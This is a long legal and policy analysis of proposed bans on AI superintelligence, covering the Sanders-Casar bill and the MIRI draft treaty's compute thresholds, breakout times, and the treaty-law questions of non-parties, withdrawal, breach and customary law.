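Legislators have mostly defined superintelligence by what it can do. In the first summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, they defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The earlier wording would have covered human-level AI, and prosecutors might have tried to apply it to models already on sale. Miotti describes superintelligence as autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If a law used that definition, any developer could try to avoid the ban by claiming that it can control its system.

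*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), by the blogger TsviBT, asks whether fuzzy definitions would really be a problem for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, since the legal system uses them all the time. A lawyer's reply, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (September 2025), argues that courts can tolerate a blurred line between murder and manslaughter because a wrong verdict does not end civilisation. The lawyer expects that an AGI ban would probably begin as product safety law, like the EU's AI Act, whose list of prohibited practices covers selling and using certain systems but not developing them. Companies would then treat fines as a business cost and go right up to the legal limit, as multinationals do with tax. The lawyer also argues that a law prohibiting whatever causes extinction would be unenforceable,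 because no one could violate it until everyone was dead.

That last argument goes too far, because the definitions in the bill and in the MIRI draft cover what a system could do, and a system could have an ability before using it. A stronger, practical objection is that nobody can safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. A developer whose training run produced a more capable system than planned might therefore violate the ban without knowing it, and a rival could not prove the violation. The American bill does answer the complaint about fines, because its penalties include prison and a "corporate death penalty", but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass Congress.

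The lawyer would prefer strict liability for acts involving precisely defined precursors, so that such an act is an offence whatever the actor intended. The models are nuclear thresholds: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These examples don't fully support the argument. Eight kilograms is the amount of plutonium from which the IAEA assumes a state could make a bomb, and it guides how quickly inspectors must notice a loss. It is not a limit on possession, and Japan lawfully holds tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from an export control arrangement among suppliers, and the NPT never defines the nuclear weapons it forbids. Nuclear law therefore combines an undefined central prohibition with measurable safeguards, as does the MIRI draft.

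### Precursors: the numbers in the MIRI draft

Both versions of the draft define superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but rely on numerical limits for day-to-day enforcement. The main limits are the same in the book version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, and the report version. The unit for hardware is the H100, an Nvidia AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

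| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and access to data; monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared sites, under monitoring |

The two versions have different rules for approving runs in the middle band. In the book version, a run normally counts as approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days. In the report version, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve the run in writing, so either country could block a medium-sized run in any member state.

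The ban's compute limit is below what many existing models used in training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. The separate cap on further training exists because the weights of many models above the limit are already public. Governments cannot recall those models, but they can try to prevent major upgrades. Negotiators would still have to settle whether several small upgrades to one model count as a single run.

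Other proposals set different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP but would begin regulation at 10²¹. S.2938, a US Senate bill, sets the threshold for "advanced" AI at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times that of the MIRI ban, according to Congress Docket. S.5616, a 2024 bill published by govinfo, would have covered data centres only if they could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

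Limits on precursors suit the supposed weather centre best. Its owner would have to declare the centre whatever its purpose, and inspectors could then rerun a sample of its declared work elsewhere to check whether the results matched. They could also restrict the numerical precision of its chips, since conventional weather simulation and AI training tend to use different kinds of arithmetic.

The vaccine laboratory would break the ban if it trained a model with as much computing power as EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a 2024 model that helps scientists design proteins and took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving cars and similar uses. In the book version, two thirds of the Executive Council must approve these, and in the report version, the United States or China could veto them. A run that turns out stronger than planned is lawful if it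 stays under the limit. To deal with such runs, the draft lets inspectors pause a monitored run that shows worrying abilities and test the finished model. This would fail if the dangerous abilities appeared in a run too small to monitor.

### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they work at half their full speed. The time in seconds for *n* chips to perform *C* operations is then

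t = C / (n × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5)

Sixteen chips manage about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need 126 million seconds, or four years, to reach 10²⁴. If Anyone Builds It gives two years because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. The same formula gives these times for larger clusters:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 4,000 years |
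| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 64 years |
| 20,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 seconds | 34 minutes | 23 days |

The cluster limit is effective because a cluster within it would need four years to exceed the training limit, which is a long time to keep a secret, and the model would be out of date by the end. The difficulty is with clusters just above the limit. The MIRI researchers think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. A cheating party could buy 1,000 chips for about $31 million at 2025 prices and exceed the training limit in just over three weeks.

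A government that expelled inspectors from a declared 20,000-chip data centre on Monday morning could pass 10²⁴ FLOP by Tuesday afternoon. The book version gives an accused state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint. Periodic visits would therefore be useless, and the draft requires either continuous monitoring or verification by inspectors that the chips are switched off.

A developer that breaches the limit is still some distance from building a superintelligence. Companies have trained many models beyond 10²⁴ FLOP, and humanity has survived them. This margin gives other states time to respond if they detect the breach early, but it also means a government might call for harsh measures over a model weaker than one anybody can download. The breakout time depends on how much compute a superintelligence would need, which nobody knows.

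### The presumption of intent

The draft closes part of this gap with a presumption. Under Article II, AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Such development is already illegal under Article IV, whatever its purpose, but the presumption also exposes it to Protective Actions, which the draft permits against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove only that an oversized, unauthorised training run took place or was under way, because its aim would be presumed.

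Ordinarily, a state that accuses another before the International Court of Justice has to prove the facts behind its claim. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court refused to shift the burden of proof to Albania merely because Albania controlled the area. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled access to any direct proof.

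There are good reasons to go further for AI. A developer knows its plans, which its rivals cannot see. The developer can avoid the presumption by asking for permission, and an honest one has little reason not to. Intent also matters less than in most crimes, because an accidental superintelligence would be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

But the inference is weak at 10²⁴ FLOP. A drug company that trained an unlicensed protein model would come under the same presumption as a secret military project. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law that treated anyone caught with illegal drugs as a trafficker unless they proved otherwise, partly because possessing a small amount is little evidence of an intention to sell. The MIRI text does not set out a way to rebut the presumption, though an accused state could offer explanations during its dispute procedure. A state that has kept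 poor records may also find it hard to prove its innocence. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its forbidden arsenal in 1991 and could not later document the destruction.

The presumption is most defensible between parties, which would have accepted it by ratifying. But Protective Actions also apply to non-parties, and a small state that never joined has not agreed to the limit or to the inference drawn from exceeding it. A presumed aim also would not show that an attack was imminent, which matters under the law on the use of force. A better clause might let the presumption justify immediate inspection and a halt to the run, but require separate evidence of danger before any harsher response. The lawyer's preference for strict liability supports this approach, because if the oversized run is itself the offence, enforcers can respond without guessing at motives.

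### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed compute limit quickly becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after *t* years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nine times as much after two years and a hundred times as much after a little over four, when a legal run would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today.

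The hardware limit would have to shrink at the same rate. To hold ability constant, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. Halfway through the third year, a single H100 could do what 16 could at the start. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in computation, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

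Treaties can keep their limits from becoming outdated by revising them regularly. Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, the parties review the ban threshold at least once a year. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the report version, either the United States or China could block that approval and keep an outdated limit in force.

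The draft is therefore also meant to slow progress in algorithms. Article VIII restricts work on better training methods, on training across scattered or consumer hardware, on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and on more efficient AI chips. An office would classify each line of research as controlled or banned. Scientists could pursue controlled research under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". There is an American precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. It remains unsettled whether that rule is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to print how the hydrogen bomb works.

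Enforcers would rely on people more than machines. They could interview former AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in risky organisations. If Anyone Builds It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. The report version adds a list of approved techniques for all monitored runs, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest forbidden research. These measures might well catch a large programme, but a small team could still escape them. A research breach would also be a poor trigger for serious sanctions, because other governments would have to take on trust what some notes or code meant.

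### The case against counting compute

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, whose 2024 critique Scher and colleagues cite, argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed compute threshold. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls the general problem "governance misspecification", meaning that a rule's measurable terms fail to capture its purpose. Developers can exploit this gap by training a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability for much less compute. They can also let a finished model reason for longer, which improves its results without further training.

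The lawyer's post predicts that officials left to themselves will choose compute limits because they are easy to measure, and that company lawyers will then find ways around them. It suggests limiting dangerous abilities instead, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive systematically. The MIRI researchers would also prefer to regulate abilities, but they reply that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and that a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model cannot wait for test results. This is a convincing case for some compute limit, but it does not show that 10²⁴ is the right one.

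In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed a more modest role for compute, as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. The MIRI draft's lower threshold works this way, while training above its upper threshold is prohibited on the basis of compute alone. Recent American bills also combine the approaches. S.2938 would let the energy secretary, with congressional approval, replace its compute-based definition, and the Sanders and Casar plan would have a federal agency monitor advanced models for dangerous abilities throughout their life cycles.

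None of these measures covers existing models that could do the forbidden research themselves. In August 2025 the MIRI researchers thought such models were not obviously good enough to bring superintelligence much closer, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Laboratories have since given AI a growing share of their research. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a deal in which China would ban recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better successors, and the United States would give China equal access to chips. Casar says his bill targets the same process, which Common Dreams describes as happening "without human input". Under that definition, a company could comply by having one engineer approve each step. To enforce a stricter rule, inspectors would need to see what laboratories ask their models to do, which would expose far more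 than counting chips.

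## The legal forms a ban can take and whom each one binds

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does not bind a government that never accepted it. A ban can take several legal forms, and the form determines who must obey it, how a government can withdraw, and what others may do if that government breaks it. The table lists six forms, roughly in order of reach.

| Form and example | How it arises | Whom it binds | How a state gets out | What others may do after a breach |
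|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment: Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Governments announce a shared policy | Nobody in law | It stops following the policy | Protest, end cooperation |
| Treaty among a few: US-Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles (1987) | Negotiation and ratification | The parties | Six months' notice | Demand an end to the breach; suspend or end the treaty |
| Near-universal treaty: NPT (1968) | The same, but open to all states | The parties, meaning nearly every state | Three months' notice | Demand an end to the breach; suspend the treaty towards the violator; go to the Security Council |
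| Security Council decision: Resolution 1540 (2004) | A Council vote under Chapter VII | All UN members | No individual exit | The Council can order sanctions |
| Customary law: ban on using chemical weapons | General practice that states accept as law | All states except persistent objectors | No exit once the rule has formed | Injured states can demand redress; so can any state if the duty is owed to all |
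| Peremptory norm: ban on aggression | Very wide agreement that the rule allows no exceptions | All states | None | Any state can complain; all must cooperate to end serious breaches by lawful means |

### What each form offers

Political commitments are promises that governments make without creating legal duties. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement among missile suppliers. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that such informal groups can change their guidelines quickly but have few members. Governments can also leave quickly. The State Department had called the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a set of political commitments, and the United States left it by presidential announcement in May 2018. Trager's standards body for AI would begin as a political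 commitment. If a member abandoned it, the others could withdraw favours but could not take countermeasures, because only a breach of a legal duty justifies those.

A treaty among a few states creates legal duties while keeping the negotiations manageable. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not bind China, which built many such missiles, and the United States later cited both China's arsenal and Russian cheating as reasons to leave. A treaty on superintelligence between the United States and China alone would likewise leave other states unbound. Scher and colleagues still defend starting with these two states in charge, because rules are easier to revise when few governments have to approve the changes.

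Near-universal treaties close most of the gap, but they take longer, and states may attach conditions when they join. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state may join with a reservation, which exempts it from part of the treaty, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main text, and a ban on superintelligence would need to do the same. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Starting a giant training run between signature and ratification would probably violate that duty.

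Customary law comes from the conduct of states. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), written by a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly elects, require a general practice that states accept as law. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it, but objecting only after the rule has formed has no effect. Custom can also extend a treaty's rules to states that are not parties to it. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Vienna Convention but treats much of it as customary law.

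A peremptory norm is a rule from which states may not depart even by agreement, so any treaty that conflicts with one is void. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), a rule of general international law, usually a customary one, becomes peremptory when a "very large and representative majority" of states accepts that it allows no exceptions. It then binds even states that have persistently objected to it. The Commission's list of examples includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture, but no ban on possessing or developing any weapon. The list is not exhaustive, but no peremptory ban on nuclear weapons has emerged in eighty years, so one on superintelligence is unlikely to emerge soon.

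Peremptory status would also be a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop development, possibly for decades, but only until it can proceed safely. Only a new peremptory norm can modify an existing one, so states would need near-worldwide agreement to lift the ban later.

### States that never join

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for non-parties without their consent. A non-party can consent to a particular obligation without joining the treaty, but Article 35 requires that the parties intend to create that obligation and that the non-party accept it expressly in writing. Rights are easier to confer, because Article 36 presumes that a state assents to a benefit until it indicates otherwise. Article 37 covers changes to these obligations and rights, and Article 38 covers custom, through which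 a treaty's rule can also come to bind non-parties.

Acceptance could matter a great deal for AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate joining any treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Taiwan's position under the NPT as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it has repeatedly said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could put its chip factories under inspection without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

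Most holdouts would need an incentive to join. Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions on those that still refuse. Sanctions would not invalidate a reluctant state's consent. The conference that adopted the Vienna Convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for cancelling a treaty. But Article 52 of the convention voids a treaty procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The MIRI draft allows military strikes on projects in non-party states, so a government that joined out of fear of them could later argue that its consent was never valid. That argument would depend on whether the threat was unlawful, but a coalition that wanted durable commitments would do better to recruit members by offering chips and trade.

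Article I of the MIRI draft tries to deal with non-parties directly by allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-parties "are denied such access". This is fairly ordinary if read as a promise among the parties not to supply outsiders. Since 2000, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had to refuse trade in certain dual-use chemicals with non-members. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying substances with non-parties, and every UN member eventually joined. World Trade Organization rules limit export bans between members but contain a security exception that the treaty's parties would surely invoke.

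The clause cannot make it unlawful for a non-party to keep the chips it already has or to make its own. This limit may have little practical effect for a small state that has to import every chip, but it matters to a coalition looking for legal grounds to seize a non-party's chips.

The same article requires each party to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states. This also changes only the rights of the parties. If party A sabotaged a data centre in non-party B, party C would be bound not to interfere, but B would keep every legal claim it had against A. If C knowingly helped with an unlawful act, it could share responsibility under the articles in *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (UN General Assembly, 2002), which the International Law Commission drafted and courts often treat as a statement of customary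 international law. If C had an older defence pact with B, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention would leave that pact in force between them, and C could not keep both the pact and its promise not to interfere.

The small state in the first test case therefore has no duty to respect the compute limit, admit inspectors or give up its chips. It is still bound by the UN Charter, by Security Council decisions if it is a UN member, and by existing custom, some of which might already apply to a superintelligence project. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court confirmed that all states have a customary duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. Lawyers could argue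 by analogy that a state hosting a superintelligence project must assess the danger, regulate the companies and warn other countries. Nobody has tested this argument for AI, and it would require the state to take care but still allow the project to continue. A government that sincerely thought the danger exaggerated could claim to have been careful enough.

### The Security Council as lawmaker

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Until 2001 the Council mostly used its Chapter VII powers against particular countries or in particular crises. After the attacks of 11 September it began to impose general duties as well, first concerning terrorist financing and then, in *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, concerning weapons of mass destruction.

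The existing treaties dealt mainly with states. In 2003 governments learned that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had been running a private network that sold nuclear technology. That September, George W. Bush asked the Council to act. Ahlström recounts that the five permanent members negotiated a text among themselves, which annoyed other governments. Many of them spoke at an open meeting on 22 April 2004, where a majority supported the aim but had reservations about the method. Six days later the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

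Resolution 1540 forbids every state to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activity, account for and physically protect sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, these duties prevail over conflicting treaties. The United States had also wanted authority to seize weapons in transit, but the Security Council refused. In 2002, Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and had to release it because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. The resolution does not authorise force, according to Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), and it provides no sanctions for states that ignore it.

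Critics of the resolution doubted that fifteen governments should write laws for more than 170 others. Some delegations complained that their parliaments would have to pass laws to meet obligations they had no chance to consider as a treaty. The resolution also promotes the non-proliferation treaties without repeating their requirement that existing owners disarm, and all five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have permanent seats on the Council. An AI resolution would raise the same suspicion, since the United States and China could write rules for everyone else and veto any measure to enforce those rules against themselves.

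Some lawyers also argue that the Council exceeded its powers in adopting Resolution 1540, because Chapter VII is meant for specific threats. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the wording of Article 39, which lets it identify "any threat to the peace". A narrower version of the argument is harder to answer, because Articles 11 and 26 of the Charter give the General Assembly and the Council only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments. The International Court of Justice also said in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that states have to respect only those arms limits they have accepted. Ahlström concludes that Resolution 1540 was not clearly outside the Council's powers. But that resolution deals mostly with private traffickers, and one that forbade governments themselves to develop a technology would be more open to this objection.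 Defenders of a ban on superintelligence could answer that superintelligence is not an armament.

Ahlström considers compliance the best practical sign of whether governments accepted the Council as a lawmaker. The Council gave them six months to report on their measures, and only 59 of 191 met the deadline. Two years after the resolution, 62 had reported nothing. Among the 129 that had reported, 80 described some export controls on relevant goods and 69 had penalties to back them. The resolution does not define words such as "appropriate" and "effective", so each government was left to judge its own laws. Most of the states that did not report were developing countries, some of which could not afford the controls, while those that did report accounted for most of the relevant trade. That pattern would be tolerable for AI chips, which only a few countries make, but less so if a state that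 had not reported hosted the forbidden data centre.

Copying Resolution 1540 for AI would not solve the first test case. The resolution's definition of a non-state actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, so it would not cover a company licensed by its host government. The Security Council would do better to address the host country by name, as it did in 2006 when Resolution 1718 ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. Such an order responds to one specific threat, so it avoids most of the objections to the Council making law, and it would bind the host country whether or not that country had joined the ban.

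### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the NPT allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject, which the state must explain to the other parties and the Security Council. Treaties without an exit clause are harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can withdraw from one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice.

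North Korea has tried to leave treaties both with and without an exit clause. In 1997 it announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN secretary-general replied that it could not leave unless all the other parties agreed, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant.

North Korea had more success in withdrawing from the NPT. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, but suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the required three months' notice remained. Several governments replied that it had to give a new three months' notice. The NPT's parties never settled whether the withdrawal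 was valid, and at their meeting that spring the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate to avoid a decision. Even if North Korea did owe a new three months' notice, that period ended in April 2003 without any decision by the Security Council, more than three years before the country's first nuclear test.

A state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for its earlier violations. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends the duty to perform the treaty from then on but leaves obligations already incurred intact. North Korea therefore remained responsible for breaking its inspection commitments while it was a party to the NPT, although that did not make its later weapons programme a breach of the treaty.

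Iran is now debating withdrawal too. In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, a group of legislators introduced a bill to leave the NPT. They argued that membership had not protected the country's nuclear sites from attack, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Attacks on inspected sites relate at least as closely to the treaty's subject as anything North Korea cited. Leaving would free Iran from the treaty's limits and routine inspections, as Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* notes. In late November, the foreign ministry said Iran had not decided to leave and still considered itself bound, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

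The MIRI draft copies the NPT's supreme-interests test for withdrawal but makes leaving slower and harder. The version published by If Anyone Builds It requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, to hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or destroy them under supervision. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The drafters admit that they found little precedent for such conditions. They cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its exit, but the Security Council adopted those sanctions under its own powers. The resolution is therefore good authority for Council action against a former party, but not for a treaty that claims to bind a state after it leaves.

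The conditions still have a better legal basis than the clauses on outsiders, because the departing state agreed to them when it joined, and the Vienna Convention lets a treaty specify which duties survive an exit. The great power in the third test case would therefore owe full compliance for twelve months. If it left with its chips, it would have broken the treaty while still a party and would remain responsible for the breach. After the twelve months, new training runs would violate the ban itself only if it had become customary law by then. Whether the state's earlier consent could justify an attack is a separate question, because no treaty can override the prohibition on aggression.

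The exit terms would be least effective against a state that withdrew to race for superintelligence, because it wouldn't scrap the hardware it needed. The MIRI researchers mention devices that might help, such as locks that stop chips from working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, but these would have to be in place before the dispute began.

### When a party breaks its promise

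Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out what the other parties may do to a treaty after a material breach. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret attempt to build a superintelligence would clearly qualify, but a late report on a small training run probably would not.

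If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In December 2018 the United States declared that Russia was in material breach of the 1987 missile treaty because it had deployed a banned cruise missile. The United States suspended its own obligations two months later and withdrew in August 2019. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. The remedy was lawful, but it left both countries free to build the missiles that the treaty had eliminated.

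When a treaty has more than two parties, the others can respond to a breach in three ways. They can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. And any party can suspend its own obligations if a single breach "radically changes the position of every party". Arms control treaties are the standard example of this last case, because each state disarms on the assumption that its rivals will too.

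For a ban on superintelligence, this last remedy would be perverse, since each state could respond to a dangerous project by starting its own. Drafters can avoid the problem because any special provisions in the treaty override Article 60. A ban could cut a violator off from chips and shared AI services while keeping the prohibition in force for everyone else. The MIRI draft moves in this direction by letting its Executive Council call for sanctions and require a violator to give up hardware.

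The party that cheats in secret, the second test case, remains fully bound. Under the articles on state responsibility in the UN General Assembly resolution, it must still perform the obligation it broke, stop the violation, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them, and repair the damage. Its government could not escape responsibility by blaming a private laboratory, because Article I of the MIRI draft obliges each party to "prohibit and prevent" such work within its borders.

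Article 48 of the responsibility articles also lets a state that has suffered no special harm demand that a violation stop, if the obligation exists for the benefit of all the parties to a treaty it has joined or is owed to the international community as a whole. The Gambia used this principle when it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, and in 2022 the International Court of Justice confirmed that any party to the Genocide Convention could bring such a case.

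A party to a superintelligence ban would probably have an even stronger claim. Article 42 treats every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all of them, as a project that threatened everyone would. Kenya or Uruguay could then object to a secret Chinese or American project in its own right. Injured states also have a clearer right to take countermeasures than states that only share an interest in the rule.

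A state that has the right to complain about a breach may still have no court that can hear the complaint. In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so only the cases against them went ahead. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

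### Custom before the machine exists

A customary ban would help most with the small state that never joins the treaty and the great power that leaves it. It would bind the small state even though that state had signed nothing. The great power would remain bound because, under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal does not release a state from duties that it also has outside the treaty. It could hardly claim to have been a persistent objector to a rule it had supported for years.

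Such a custom could in principle form before anyone builds a superintelligence. According to the International Law Commission, no minimum period is necessary, and laws, official statements and even inaction can count as practice. Blinding lasers offer some support, because in 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that customary law forbade their use in war, only ten years after the protocol on them and with almost no use on record. However, the United States has criticised the Committee's methods in general, and the laser rule covers use, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to cover development. Starting early is also politically easier, because no government yet has a superintelligence to give up.

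But nobody yet knows how to build one, so the fact that nobody has done so is not evidence of a legal rule. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states create custom by abstaining only if they abstain out of a sense of legal duty. Governments would therefore have to stop projects they could otherwise allow, and say that the law required it. They could do this now by refusing permission for very large training runs or by protesting against other countries' projects.

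Little of what has happened so far meets that standard. The tens of thousands of people who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition were not acting for states, so their signatures do not count as practice. The appeal that Finland and Norway launched does come from governments, but it is for oversight rather than a ban. The British and American bills would count if they became law. Meanwhile, companies in the United States openly pursue superintelligence, and the US government has said it will not slow down.

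That opposition would probably be decisive. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that a rule can become custom quickly, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule especially affects. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court declined to find a customary ban on their use after fifty years without a nuclear attack, partly because several powerful states still relied on deterrence. The states with leading AI laboratories would carry similar weight in any argument about superintelligence. A hundred governments without such laboratories could not create the rule over American and Chinese objections, and even if the rule formed, it would not bind a state that had persistently objected to it.

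Custom is therefore more likely to follow a treaty between the leading AI powers than to replace one. If both observed the ban for several years, treated it as a legal duty and protested when other states violated it, a customary rule could form well before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence. The rule would probably cover only the central prohibition, because custom seldom produces exact numbers or inspection procedures. A state outside the treaty might have to refrain from building superintelligence without having to count its chips or admit inspectors.

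## Who decides that the ban has been broken

A government that breaks a ban will usually deny it. Other states then have to find out what happened, decide whether it was a violation and choose how to respond. Criminal justice divides these jobs among the police, the jury and the judge, and arms control treaties tend to divide them too. Political arguments often blur the division, as when critics blame inspectors, who can only report what they see, for failing to stop a weapons programme.

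| Regime | Who finds the facts | Who rules on a violation | Who orders a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's board of 35 states | The Security Council |
| Chemical | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its 41-state Executive Council and the conference of all members | The conference can suspend a member's rights; the Security Council can bind all states |
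| Biological | Each party's own intelligence service, unless the Security Council investigates | Each party for itself | The Security Council |

### From the inspectors to the Council

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and take samples, and the agency's director general reports the results to the board. The board decides whether a state has breached its safeguards agreement, the contract under which it admits inspectors. Under the agency's statute, the board "shall" report such a breach to the Security Council, but the statute sets no deadline.

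Iran's case moved through this chain very slowly. Inspectors had been asking about uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites since 2018, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. The board ruled Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing the country's nuclear facilities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting the breach required another resolution. The board postponed that resolution three times before passing it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

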